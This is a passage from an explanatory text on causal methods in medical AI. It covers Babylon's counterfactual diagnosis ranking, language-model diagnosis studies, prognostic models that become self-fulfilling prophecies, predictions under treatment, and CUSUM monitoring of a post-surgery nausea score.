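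The network combines causes by a rule called noisy-OR. Each disease the patient has gets one independent chance to produce a given symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one of them succeeds. If λ is the chance that a particular cause fails to produce the symptom, then

P(symptom absent) = λ(other) × λ₁ × λ₂ × …

with one λ for each disease the patient has that can cause the symptom, and λ(other) for causes outside the model. A symptom with ten possible diseases behind it therefore needs 11 numbers, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations of those diseases.

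An ordinary diagnostic program enters the patient's symptoms and risk factors into a network like this, calculates the probability of each disease, and lists the most probable first.

### How a probable disease can be the wrong answer

Richens and colleagues give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many elderly smokers have emphysema, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something like angina.

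An invented example with chest pain as the only symptom shows how the ordinary ranking goes wrong. Of 10,000 elderly smokers, 4,000 have emphysema and 500 have angina, and having one does not affect the chance of having the other. Angina causes chest pain in 80% of the people who have it, so its λ is 0.2. Emphysema never causes chest pain in this example. Causes outside the model, such as a pulled muscle, produce chest pain in 10% of all 10,000 smokers.

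Of the 500 people with angina, 410 have chest pain (500 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9)), and 950 of the other 9,500 people do too. Among these 1,360 people, 544 (40%) have emphysema and 410 (30%) have angina, so the program lists emphysema first. The probability of emphysema is correct, but it was also 40% before anyone mentioned chest pain.

### Two counterfactual rankings

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened to this patient if one thing had been different. Richens and colleagues propose two ways to rank diseases by such questions. Expected disablement is the number of the patient's symptoms that would disappear if a doctor could cure the disease and change nothing else:

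expected disablement of D = Σ P(S would be absent | evidence, do(D = absent)).

Expected sufficiency is the number that would remain if the doctor could remove every other possible cause:

expected sufficiency of D = Σ P(S would still be present | evidence, do(all other causes = absent)).

Both sums run over the patient's symptoms S, and "do" marks a change someone makes rather than a fact someone observes.

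In the example, angina causes chest pain in 400 of the 500 people who have it. Forty of those 400 would have chest pain anyway, from a pulled muscle or similar, so curing angina would relieve 360 people. Angina's expected disablement is therefore 360/1,360, or 0.26. Its expected sufficiency is 400/1,360, or 0.29, because this measure includes the 40 people with two causes. Another ten people have both angina and chest pain, but they count towards neither figure because angina doesn't cause their pain. Emphysema scores zero on both measures, since no arrow connects it to chest pain, and angina moves to the top of the ranking.

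The researchers calculate these scores in a large network by pairing the real patient with an imaginary copy who lacks the disease. The same chance events happen to both, so if the patient has pulled a muscle, the copy has too.

When a patient has several symptoms, a disease's scores for each symptom are added together. A disease with a 30% probability that would account for all three of the smoker's symptoms can score 0.9, ahead of a disease with a 50% probability that could explain only one. The score is designed to favour simple explanations, but it gives nausea the same weight as chest pain. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019), the preprint of the paper, suggests weighting the symptoms when the aim is to choose a treatment.

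### The test against 44 doctors

The researchers used 1,671 vignettes, short cases written by a separate panel of doctors. They used the same network to rank the diseases for each vignette in the ordinary way and by each counterfactual measure. The two counterfactual measures gave almost identical results, so the figures below are for expected sufficiency.

| How common the true disease is | Vignettes | Its average position, ordinary ranking | Its average position, counterfactual ranking | Counterfactual ranking placed it higher | Ordinary ranking placed it higher |
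|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 131 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 15% | 2% |
| Common | 413 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 19% | 2% |
| Uncommon | 546 | 3.72 | 3.01 | 25% | 2% |
| Rare | 353 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 29% | 3% |
| Very rare | 210 | 5.45 | 4.38 | 33% | 2% |
| All, including 18 extremely rare | 1,671 | 3.81 | 3.16 | 25% | 2% |

Accuracy was only 2.5% higher when the researchers counted just the first disease on each list, but lists of more than five diseases left out the correct one about 30% less often. The method would therefore help a doctor more to decide what else to rule out than to choose the leading diagnosis.

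Each of 44 doctors diagnosed at least 50 of the vignettes, naming as many diseases as they liked (2.58 on average). For each vignette, the program gave a list of the same length as the doctor's. The doctors' lists included the true disease 71.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary ranking and 77.3% for the counterfactual one. According to the paper's table, the counterfactual ranking beat 32 doctors, tied with one and lost to 11. (The text gives 12, which would make 45 doctors.) The difference was statistically significant for 20 of the doctors it beat and four of those it lost to.

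### How far to trust the result

The comparison between the two rankings is clean because only the question put to the network changed. The main weakness is the cases. The panel wrote each vignette to show a typical patient with one particular disease, so the correct answer was always a disease that caused the symptoms, which is what the counterfactual ranking is designed to find. The test was fair if diagnosis means explaining symptoms, as Richens and colleagues argue. But a doctor may also want to find a disease that isn't causing today's complaint, such as the smoker's emphysema, because it still needs treatment.

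Rare diseases also made up about a third of the vignettes, a much larger share than a family doctor would see. The ranking improved most on these cases, so the gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

The comparison with doctors is harder to interpret. The doctors could read case notes that the program did not receive. But the panel matched symptoms to those in the network where possible, so the program did not have to work out what patients meant by phrases such as "a funny feeling in my chest". Neither the doctors nor the program could examine the patient or ask further questions. The researchers' employer, Babylon, also stood to gain from a good result. The researchers published the data behind their findings, but checking the full vignettes required Babylon's approval and a signed non-disclosure agreement.

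The ranking also depends on the network having the right arrows. Suppose emphysema does cause chest pain in 20% of the people who have it. It would then account for the pain of 800 of the 10,000 smokers, twice as many as angina, and should come first. If the network's builders had left out the arrow from emphysema to chest pain, the counterfactual ranking would give emphysema a score of zero, while the ordinary ranking would still list it first, at 40%. A causal method can do worse than a correlational one when the causal knowledge is wrong.

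As with the pneumonia models, patient data alone cannot show which arrows are right. The noisy-OR rule can also be wrong. For example, a symptom might appear only when a patient has two diseases at once. Neither disease is sufficient by itself in that case, and Richens and colleagues recommend expected disablement instead.

### What happened to Babylon

The counterfactual ranking may never have reached patients. According to the preprint, the network in the experiment was not the one Babylon used in its product. Lovell reported in 2020, in *Babylon study finds new AI with ‘imagination’ is more effective than GPs*, that the company's symptom checkers had so far relied on correlations. Babylon obtained an American patent on the method in July 2022, *Counterfactual Measure for Medical Diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2022).

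The live product had already drawn criticism. In February 2019 the oncologist David Watkins published a video of a test in which he posed as a 66-year-old woman with a painful breast lump. According to an article from LSE, the chatbot gave osteoporosis as one of the most likely diagnoses, although such a lump can be a sign of breast cancer. Osteoporosis is common in women of that age but does not cause breast lumps, so this looks a lot like the emphysema error. However, the video could not show what had gone wrong inside the program. By late 2020 the British medicines regulator was reclassifying Babylon's products.

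Babylon failed for financial reasons. It lost $221.4 million in 2022, and neither its AI triage nor its digital medical practice brought in enough revenue, according to Medical Device Network. Fierce Healthcare's *Once a 'unicorn,' Babylon Health sells UK business to eMed* reports that in August 2023 Babylon's American business entered bankruptcy proceedings and its British business went into administration. The American company eMed bought much of the British business. The administration included Babylon Partners, the subsidiary that held the symptom checker and triage tools (Sifted's *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (2023)) and owned the patent.

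### Language models diagnose without a network

Richens and colleagues expected that machine learning without causal reasoning would struggle to surpass experts in some fields. Language models have since done very well at diagnosis without being given a causal network.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with attending physicians on 76 emergency department cases. At triage, when least was known about the patient, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The sample was small, and these percentages amount to 51 cases for the model and 38 to 42 for the physicians. The cases came from real patients, unlike Babylon's vignettes, but the model worked only from text in their records. Brodeur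 and colleagues call for prospective trials.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), from Microsoft AI, used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, revealing each one step by step so that the program had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft's system, which has a language model play a panel of physicians, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly with OpenAI's o3 model. Generalist physicians averaged 20%, and the tests and visits they ordered cost more. The gap would probably be smaller in everyday practice, because a generalist would normally refer patients like these to a specialist.

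These results don't show whether the models reason about causes or have absorbed very many correlations. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025) tested how well correlations alone can predict a diagnosis. They used 719 diagnosis questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each with five possible answers. For each answer, they counted how often the disease appeared near the patient's main symptoms in a huge collection of text, then combined the counts into a score. This method answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a small language model trained on the same text. With another collection of text, counting answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 47.0% for the older LLaMA 65B model.

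Current models are far more accurate than either of these, so the study cannot show that they also rely on counting, but it does show that a moderate exam score is poor evidence of causal reasoning. Jia and colleagues also cite research in which DXplain, a probabilistic diagnosis program from the 1980s, still beat language models on unpublished cases. *Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review, describes the causal abilities of medical language models as debated, though it reports that GPT-4 could tell which of two variables caused the other well enough to diagnose nerve pain.

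### Adding causes to a language model

One way to add causal reasoning is to use the counterfactual question without the network. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a language model play specialists discussing a case. They remove or change a finding in the patient's notes, such as a fever, and measure how much the model's confidence in each diagnosis changes. Across three sets of cases, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 39.0%, which was 13.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The gain was 2.2 points for a small medical model that was already good at such cases, and 4.1 points over the next-best method for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Two physicians preferred the method's explanations, but both co-wrote the paper.

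This test, by You and colleagues, examines how the diagnosis would change without the symptom. Richens and colleagues at Babylon ask the reverse, whether the symptom would go away without the disease. The answers can differ. If a patient's notes don't mention smoking, nicotine-stained fingers make emphysema more likely, so deleting the stains from the notes should lower the model's confidence in that diagnosis, even though curing emphysema would not remove them from the patient's fingers.

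Other researchers have the language model build an explicit network. The program in *DocCHA* (2025) draws a causal graph linking the patient's symptoms and history to possible diagnoses, then checks the arrows against medical databases. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-layer noisy-OR network much like Babylon's. A language model takes the symptoms and risk factors from a small set of patients' notes and the arrows from medical reference pages, and estimates the probabilities itself. A second language model then interviews a simulated patient, using the network's probabilities to choose questions and make the diagnosis.

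The table shows how often the first diagnosis was correct.

| Language model | Synthetic patients: alone | With network | Lung cases from hospital notes: alone | With network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37% | 47% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 48% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 67% | 63% | 64% |

The network helped the small models a lot and the large ones hardly at all. Saley and colleagues think the larger models already do most of this reasoning implicitly.

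Their network ranks diseases by ordinary probability, but it assumes that each patient has only one disease, which partly solves the emphysema problem. If the smoker can't have both diseases, a diagnosis of emphysema has to explain the chest pain without angina. The network allows only a 0.1% chance that a symptom has a cause outside it, so with the invented numbers above, angina becomes about 100 times as likely as emphysema. But the network can't represent a smoker who has both.

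Saley and colleagues also measured how much the network's quality matters by replacing its parts one at a time with better versions derived from a million of the synthetic patients. With the better list of symptoms and risk factors, Qwen3 8B was right 47% of the time. Better arrows raised this to 57%, and better probabilities raised it to 63%. The arrows made the largest difference, which supports the concern about Babylon's network, although the size of each gain may depend on the order of the replacements.

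Even with all three improvements, the small model was less accurate than Gemini alone. An explicit network is therefore most useful to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers to protect privacy or save money. Doctors can also correct the network's arrows, as they could correct the graphs in the readable pneumonia model.

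## Predicting survival to decide on radiotherapy

Doctors choosing a treatment often consult a model that predicts how the patient will do. If the treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, they may reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome. In small-cell lung cancer, prognostic scores such as the Manchester score exist partly to stop doctors overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. Using a model this way can shorten patients' lives and make the model look more accurate than before, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025).

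### Treating the wrong patients

In a hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and specialists advise the centre to give it to fewer people. The centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

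Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. These numbers are invented.

| Tumour | Survive a year with radiotherapy | Survive a year without it | Lives saved by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Slow-growing | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The centre gave everyone radiotherapy in the past, so the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and 60% for slow-growing ones. Both predictions are correct for patients who get radiotherapy. If the centre now withholds it from everyone with a predicted survival below 50%, only 10 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive the year instead of 40.

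Meanwhile, the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.77. The 2023 preprint of the paper shows that when a model makes only two different predictions, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors given the higher prediction and the share of non-survivors given the lower one. Before the change, both shares were 60 out of 100. Afterwards, 60 of the 70 survivors had the higher prediction (86%) and 90 of the 130 non-survivors had the lower one (69%), which average 77%. The model is unchanged, but it separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly because the patients it ranked lower now get worse care.

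If the centre has to halve its use of radiotherapy, it should treat the fast-growing tumours instead. Then 90 of the 200 patients survive, 20 more than under the model's policy, but the AUROC falls to 0.55. A committee that used the AUROC to choose between the two policies would pick the one with more deaths.

### When a higher AUROC goes with harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and two groups of patients. Before they have the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. The outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. The mix of patients stays the same. The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it.

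When a treatment helps both kinds of patient, even if not equally, the results fall into four cases.

| Whom doctors treat after the model arrives | Whom they treated before | AUROC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Rises | Harm |
| Those likely to do well | No one | Rises | Benefit |
| Those likely to do badly | Everyone | Falls | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | No one | Falls | Benefit |

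In each case, care changes for only one group, and the AUROC rises if the change widens the gap between the groups. In the first row, radiotherapy, the group with the worse outlook does even worse, so the AUROC rises. In the last row, doctors start giving a preventive drug to high-risk patients, whose risk drops towards everyone else's, so the model separates the groups less well. When a treatment helps everyone, whether the AUROC rises or falls depends on whom doctors now treat, but whether patients are harmed depends on whom doctors treated before. The change in AUROC therefore doesn't show whether patients are better off.

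A change in AUROC does give a clue to whether the model did harm if the treatment might be hurting one of the groups. If doctors used to treat everyone, now treat only those likely to do well, and the AUROC falls, the patients who lost the treatment must be doing better without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest this reasoning for checking afterwards whether a model did harm, but do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

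This harm doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on past patients, so an excellent AUROC at several hospitals doesn't prevent it. It also doesn't require extreme treatment effects. In simulations with a range of plausible effects, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

A hospital could make the opposite mistake and withdraw a useful model because its AUROC has fallen. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility affects how to interpret results such as Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis score, although the different definitions of sepsis already explain much of the lower AUROC in that test.

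This setting is simpler than real practice, where doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. Most models also use many measurements, a case the researchers leave to future work. They define harm by the predicted outcome alone. A patient with a few months to live might reasonably give up some chance of a longer life to avoid the side effects of radiotherapy, but survival figures don't include those side effects.

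### What a calibration check would show

In the worked example, a calibration check would reveal the harm, because the model predicts that 40 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 10 do. The check would not show what caused the gap, though, since sicker patients or faulty data could also produce it.

A common response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent records. The retrained model would predict 10% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is correct for patients who don't get radiotherapy. Its calibration would be perfect and its AUROC would be 0.77, so the centre would have an apparently excellent model that gives these patients almost no chance of survival. The hypothetical ECMO model described earlier went wrong in the same way. To avoid this, someone has to notice that deaths rose when the treatment policy changed.

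Good calibration is not reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for each kind of patient either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. A calibrated model's predictions add up to the number of people who survive, so if the same kinds of patients keep arriving and the model gives them the same predictions, the number of survivors must also stay the same. This also affects any hospital that monitors a score after it has changed treatment, as in the nausea case in the next section.

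The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes too far. In their version of the example, radiotherapy does not affect the survival of patients with slow-growing tumours. If the centre stopped treating those patients, every survival prediction would stay correct and the patients would avoid the side effects, which was the policy's purpose.

### Predicting survival under each treatment

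Patients with a poor outlook had more to gain from treatment than those with a better one, the opposite of what the centre had assumed. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that models which ignore treatment rely on a steady relationship between a patient's risk and the benefit of treatment.

The remedy is to predict the outcome under each treatment the doctor is considering:

P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x).

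X is what the doctor knows about the patient, a is a treatment option, and Y(a) is 1 if the patient would survive the year under that option. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, the probability of surviving the year is 40% with radiotherapy and 10% without it. The doctor and patient can weigh this difference of 30 percentage points against the side effects. An ordinary model gives only the 40% figure, so they can't tell how much of it is due to the treatment.

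Estimating both figures from hospital records requires two main assumptions. The first, as before, is no unmeasured confounding, which means that the records include every important common cause of treatment and outcome. The second is positivity, which means that every kind of patient sometimes gets each treatment. The centre gave everyone radiotherapy, so its own records violate positivity, as the pneumonia records did for patients with asthma. "Treatment" must also mean the same thing in the records as it will in practice.

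Suppose another hospital has records of 200 patients with fast-growing tumours, half of them fit and half frail, and its doctors prefer to give radiotherapy to fit patients.

| Patients | Number | Survived a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fit, treated | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Fit, untreated | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| Frail, treated | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Frail, untreated | 80 | 4 (5%) |

In the raw figures, 52% of treated patients survived, compared with 7% of untreated patients. This 45-point gap exaggerates the benefit of treatment because most of the treated patients were fit.

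Outcome modelling, also known as G-computation, starts with a model that predicts survival from fitness and treatment. The analyst uses it to predict average survival if all 200 patients had radiotherapy and if none did. The average is (100 × 60% + 100 × 20%) / 200 = 40% with treatment and 10% without it.

Inverse weighting uses a model of the doctors' choices instead. The analyst estimates each patient's chance of getting the treatment they got, and weights the patient by one divided by that chance. A fit patient had an 80% chance of radiotherapy, so each treated fit patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. A frail patient had a 20% chance, so each treated frail patient counts as five. The treated group now represents 200 people, half of them frail. Its 48 fit survivors and 4 frail survivors count as 48 × 1.25 + 4 × 5 = 80 people, a survival rate of 40%. The same calculation for the untreated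 patients gives 10%.

If the doctor enters whether the patient is fit or frail, the model doesn't have to average over the two. It can give 60% and 15% for a fit patient, and 20% and 5% for a frail one.

With dozens of variables the two methods can disagree, because outcome modelling relies on predicting survival accurately, while weighting relies on predicting which patients doctors treat. They also differ when treatment is rare. If doctors treated only one frail patient in 100, weighting would count that patient as 100 people, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether that one patient survived. Outcome modelling would give a more stable estimate, but mostly by assuming that frail patients respond much as fit ones do. If the hospital had never recorded frailty, both methods would give the misleading 52% and 7%.

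### Heart disease with and without treatment

Most work on such models so far concerns preventing heart disease and strokes. Many people start taking cholesterol-lowering statins after a doctor assesses their risk, so their records understate the risk they would have had without the drug. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) corrected for this in the records of 1.68 million British patients, none of whom had taken statins at the start. They fixed the drug's effect at the 25% reduction in risk found in trials, rather than estimating it from the records. Their model predicts "statin-naive" risk, meaning the risk if the patient does not start the drug.

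Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, extended the idea to several treatments and repeated visits, using the records of 4 million people in Britain. Their example is an imaginary 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. With an ordinary model, her predicted ten-year risk is 15.3% without blood-pressure drugs and 17.7% with them, the same reversal as in the earlier PREDICT example. When the researchers fixed the drugs' effect at a value from published evidence, her predicted risk was 17.3% without them and 12.8% with them.

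The corrected model creates a new problem at Jane's next visit, because it counts the drugs' benefit twice. Suppose she takes the drugs and returns after three months with a blood pressure of 120. The model now puts her risk on the drugs at 11.1%, although they have only had the effect already included in the first prediction. It lowers her risk once because she takes the drugs and again because her blood pressure has fallen. One solution is to keep entering her blood pressure from before treatment, but this becomes unwieldy with several treatments that affect several measurements.

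Sperrin and colleagues built a two-part model for that situation. The first part forecasts Jane's risk if she continues as she is. The second adjusts the forecast for changes in blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, using effects reported in published reviews.

| What Jane does | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.9% |
| Takes a statin | 12.6% |
| Takes blood-pressure drugs and reaches 120 | 10.7% |
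| Diets and lowers her body mass index from 30 to 25 | 15.2% |
| Gets all three measurements to healthy levels | 6.2% |

A doctor could use these figures to discuss the options with her in a way that a single risk score does not allow. The University of Manchester's *CHARIOT* project, which ran until the end of 2024, aimed to put such a tool in the health record that patients can see. The researchers assume that a given fall in blood pressure has the same benefit whether it comes from a drug or a diet, apart from any other effects they add to the model explicitly. This lets the model handle treatments that records rarely mention, such as exercise, but the researchers say the assumption needs testing.

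Causal methods can also disagree with one another. *Making predictions under interventions* compared several on data from PREDICT. For smokers, whose median risk was 3.9%, an ordinary model predicted that quitting would reduce it to 2.5%, and a causal one predicted 2.8%. For people whose median risk was 4.9% before lowering their blood pressure, the causal methods alone gave estimates from 3.2% to 4.5% afterwards, so the largest predicted benefit was about four times the smallest. A patient deciding whether to take a drug for life might well choose differently depending on which method the developer had used.

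### What trials can supply and test

The main objection to these models is that the data cannot rule out unmeasured confounding. Sperrin and colleagues tried to check the two-part model by inverse weighting, using people who stayed on one treatment to represent everyone else. The model appeared to be poorly calibrated, but a few people had such large weights that the sample was effectively very small. When the researchers estimated the treatments' effects under the same assumptions, the results were the reverse of what trials had shown, even with 4 million records. They suspect that some confounding remained.

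Neither the failed check nor the good calibration that the researchers report proves whether the model is right. They obtained the calibration result by assuming that the imported treatment effects were correct, so it gives much stronger support to the forecast of Jane's risk if she changes nothing than to the forecast of what a statin would do for her.

Randomised trials are the best answer to the objection. They assign treatment at random, so the choice cannot depend on frailty or anything else, recorded or not, and every kind of patient in the trial can get either treatment. Researchers can take the average effect from a trial, as Xu and colleagues did, or build the whole model on trial participants. *Differentiated effect of hypothermia versus normothermia after cardiac arrest by neurological status* (2026) takes the second approach, using randomised data to predict each patient's outcome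 with and without cooling after a cardiac arrest.

Importing an average treatment effect from a trial has its own risks. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* warns that a drug may work less well in routine care than in a trial, and that trial participants may differ from a clinic's patients. An average can also hide important differences between patients. In the radiotherapy example, one group gains 30 points and the other 10, but a model that applied the average to everyone would predict a gain of 20 for both.

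Trials can also test an existing model. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* calls direct validation of individual effects impossible, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. But groups can be compared. In any trial of two treatments, some participants get the one the model would have recommended and others get the alternative, by chance. If the model's recommendations are good, the first group should do better.

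*Personalized Treatment Selection for Digital Eating Disorder Interventions* (2026) made this comparison for 214 people randomly assigned to one of two online programmes. On a scale where higher scores mean worse symptoms, the model predicted that people would score an average of 0.33 points lower after the better programme for them than after the worse one. The 99 people who got the recommended programme finished with an average score of 3.07, and the 115 who got the other one finished with 2.95. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a true benefit as large as the model predicted.

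Studies without randomisation can make models look much more effective. *Machine Learning–Based Selection of Resection vs Transplant and Survival in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2025) estimated that following a model's choice between removing part of the liver and transplanting a new one would cut the death rate by 54%. The estimate comes from a counterfactual analysis of 3,915 past patients, the same group the researchers used to develop the model. Only 296 of them had a transplant. Patients have to stay well enough to reach that operation, so those who had it may differ from the rest in ways the model does not account for. The estimate is large enough to justify a trial, but it does not yet justify changing who gets a transplant.

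Correct predictions help only if doctors and patients act on them, and testing that requires a trial of the tool itself. PETRUSHKA, a British web-based tool, ranks antidepressants for each patient. *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility* reports that its developers used data from 130 trials with more than 40,000 participants and the records of more than 25 million patients. Patients also say which side effects they most want to avoid. The protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (2019), describes a randomised trial against usual care that measures whether patients keep taking their drug and whether they respond to it. Such a trial could show that the tool helps, but not whether the benefit comes from the predictions or from the conversation about side effects.

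Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard trials that randomise groups of caregivers as the gold standard for causal models too. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping trials up to date by making them adaptive, so that they can accommodate changes to the model. They also want hospitals to decide in advance which monitoring results should trigger a new trial, and to track deaths and complications as well as accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, tracking deaths would show them rising from 100 to 130 in every 200 patients while the AUROC improved.

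## Monitoring a nausea score that changes who gets treated

A score that prompts useful treatment can look less accurate because the treatment works, whereas the radiotherapy model looked better after it did harm. For example, treating a patient after a correct warning of low blood pressure made the warning look like a false alarm. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways for a hospital to monitor such a score. The researchers, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the FDA, simulated all the patient data in their case study.

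The hypothetical score predicts whether a patient will have nausea or vomiting after surgery, a common side effect of anaesthesia, and doctors can respond with a preventive drug. This version of the simulation comes from the paper's appendix. The main text describes the same simulation using unplanned hospital readmissions, with a follow-up appointment as the treatment. The statistics are the same for both, but nausea is the easier example to follow because doctors know the outcome within a day or two.

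### When success looks like decay

Suppose a hospital's score flags 100 surgical patients whose risk of nausea is 40% without an anti-nausea drug. Before doctors see the score, 40 of these patients get nausea, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%. Doctors then start giving the drug to everyone flagged, which halves their risk. Only 20 of the 100 now get nausea, and the PPV appears to fall to 20%, although the score picks out the same patients as before.

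The hospital would also see a PPV of 20% if doctors ignored the score and it really had deteriorated, so that the patients it flagged had only a 20% risk of nausea. The hospital can't tell from the PPV alone which of the two has happened.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how large the distortion can get. They took a published model of deterioration in hospital patients and altered the outcomes in its data to simulate doctors treating more of the patients it flagged. The model's AUROC was 0.86 on the original data. When nearly every flagged patient in the simulation got a treatment that nearly always worked, the same model's AUROC dropped to 0.24, far worse than guessing.

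Some reactions to a score instead make it look more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues note that emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient with a high readmission-risk score. The readmission would then count as a correct prediction even if the patient didn't need to come back.

### What retraining would teach the model

A hospital that sees the PPV fall to 20% might retrain the model on its latest records. Unless the model accounts for the drug, it will estimate these patients' risk at 20%. If doctors give the drug only when the estimated risk is above 30%, they will stop giving it to this group, and 40 in every 100 will again be sick. Retraining again would restore the 40% estimate, doctors would resume treatment, and the cycle would repeat.

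A more effective drug makes the error worse. If the drug cuts these patients' risk from 40% to 5%, the retrained model will rank them below ordinary patients, whose risk is 10%, so the patients most prone to nausea will look the safest. This repeats the asthma error, except that here the misleading records come from successful treatment prompted by the score.

Adding the drug as another model input is not a reliable fix, because the model may link treatment to higher risk, as PREDICT did. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding it can widen the gap between predicted and actual outcomes. The simulated nausea score avoids the problem because it predicts each patient's risk with and without the drug, and Feng and colleagues trained it on 5,000 simulated patients who received the drug at random.

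### How a CUSUM chart works

The control chart described earlier plots each week's figure separately. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations patient by patient, so it can detect a modest but lasting change that no single week's figure would show.

Suppose the hospital wants at least 90% of patients called low-risk to stay well. Each patient who stays well adds −0.1 (0.9 − 1) to a running sum, and each who gets nausea adds 0.9 (0.9 − 0). The additions cancel out if exactly nine in ten patients stay well, but if only eight in ten do, the sum rises by 1 for every ten patients.

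The sum restarts from zero whenever it would become negative. Without this rule, a long good period would hide a later problem. If 95% of the first 500 patients stayed well, a sum without restarts would be −25, and if the rate then fell to 80%, the sum would take another 250 patients to return to zero. Restarting has the same effect as checking every date on which the problem might have begun and using the one with the largest total since then.

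Here is a short sequence with an alarm limit of 2.

| Patient | Outcome | Added to the sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Well | −0.1 each | 0 |
| 6 | Nausea | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 and 8 | Well | −0.1 each | 0.7 |
| 9 | Nausea | +0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 and 11 | Well | −0.1 each | 1.4 |
| 12 | Nausea | +0.9 | 2.3 (alarm) |

Three of the last seven patients were sick. If the true rate were 10%, at least three of any given seven patients would be sick about 2.6% of the time, so a limit of 2 would cause frequent false alarms over thousands of patients.

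Feng and colleagues simulate many sequences of patients for whom the score is only just acceptable, then set limits that only a fixed share of these sequences cross. In the case study, the share was 10% over 4,000 patients. A hospital that wanted fewer false alarms would have to set the limits higher and wait longer to detect a real problem.

### What the chart should check

A chart needs a definition of acceptable performance, and Feng and colleagues compare three. The most familiar requires the average predictive values to stay above set levels. These values are the PPV and the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of patients called low-risk who stay well and the figure used in the worked example. The score predicts risk both with and without the drug, so there are four values to track. Hospital committees already understand them, but an average can hide a problem. If the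 risk rises by ten percentage points in 40% of patients, the average risk rises by only four points.

A stricter criterion requires the predictive values to be maintained in each of several groups chosen in advance, such as older patients or women. The hospital then needs enough data to set a level for each group, and it must use higher limits because more comparisons produce more false alarms. The stricter criterion helps only if the groups roughly match the patients affected by a decline.

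The strictest criterion is that predictions are not overconfident for any kind of patient. A prediction below 50% is overconfident if the true risk is higher, and one above 50% is overconfident if the true risk is lower. If the score says 10% and the true rate is 15%, that counts against it, but a true rate of 5% does not. With a tolerance of two percentage points, each patient adds an amount that depends on the predicted risk:

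| Predicted risk | Added if the patient stays well | Added if the patient gets nausea |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.04 | +0.96 |
| 10% | −0.12 | +0.88 |
| 40% | −0.42 | +0.58 |
| 80% | +0.78 | −0.22 |

In this chart, nausea counts as stronger evidence against the score when the predicted risk was 2% than when it was 40%. A chart of predictive values with a 50% cut-off would not distinguish between the first three rows.

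However, the total does not correspond to any figure doctors normally use. It is also sensitive enough to trigger an alarm over a small group of patients, or over a score that was poorly calibrated from the start and has not deteriorated.

### Raw records, weighted records and random treatment

Each criterion concerns what would happen to patients with or without the drug, but the records show only one of these outcomes for each patient. The naive version of the chart uses predictive values calculated from the raw records, without accounting for the missing outcomes.

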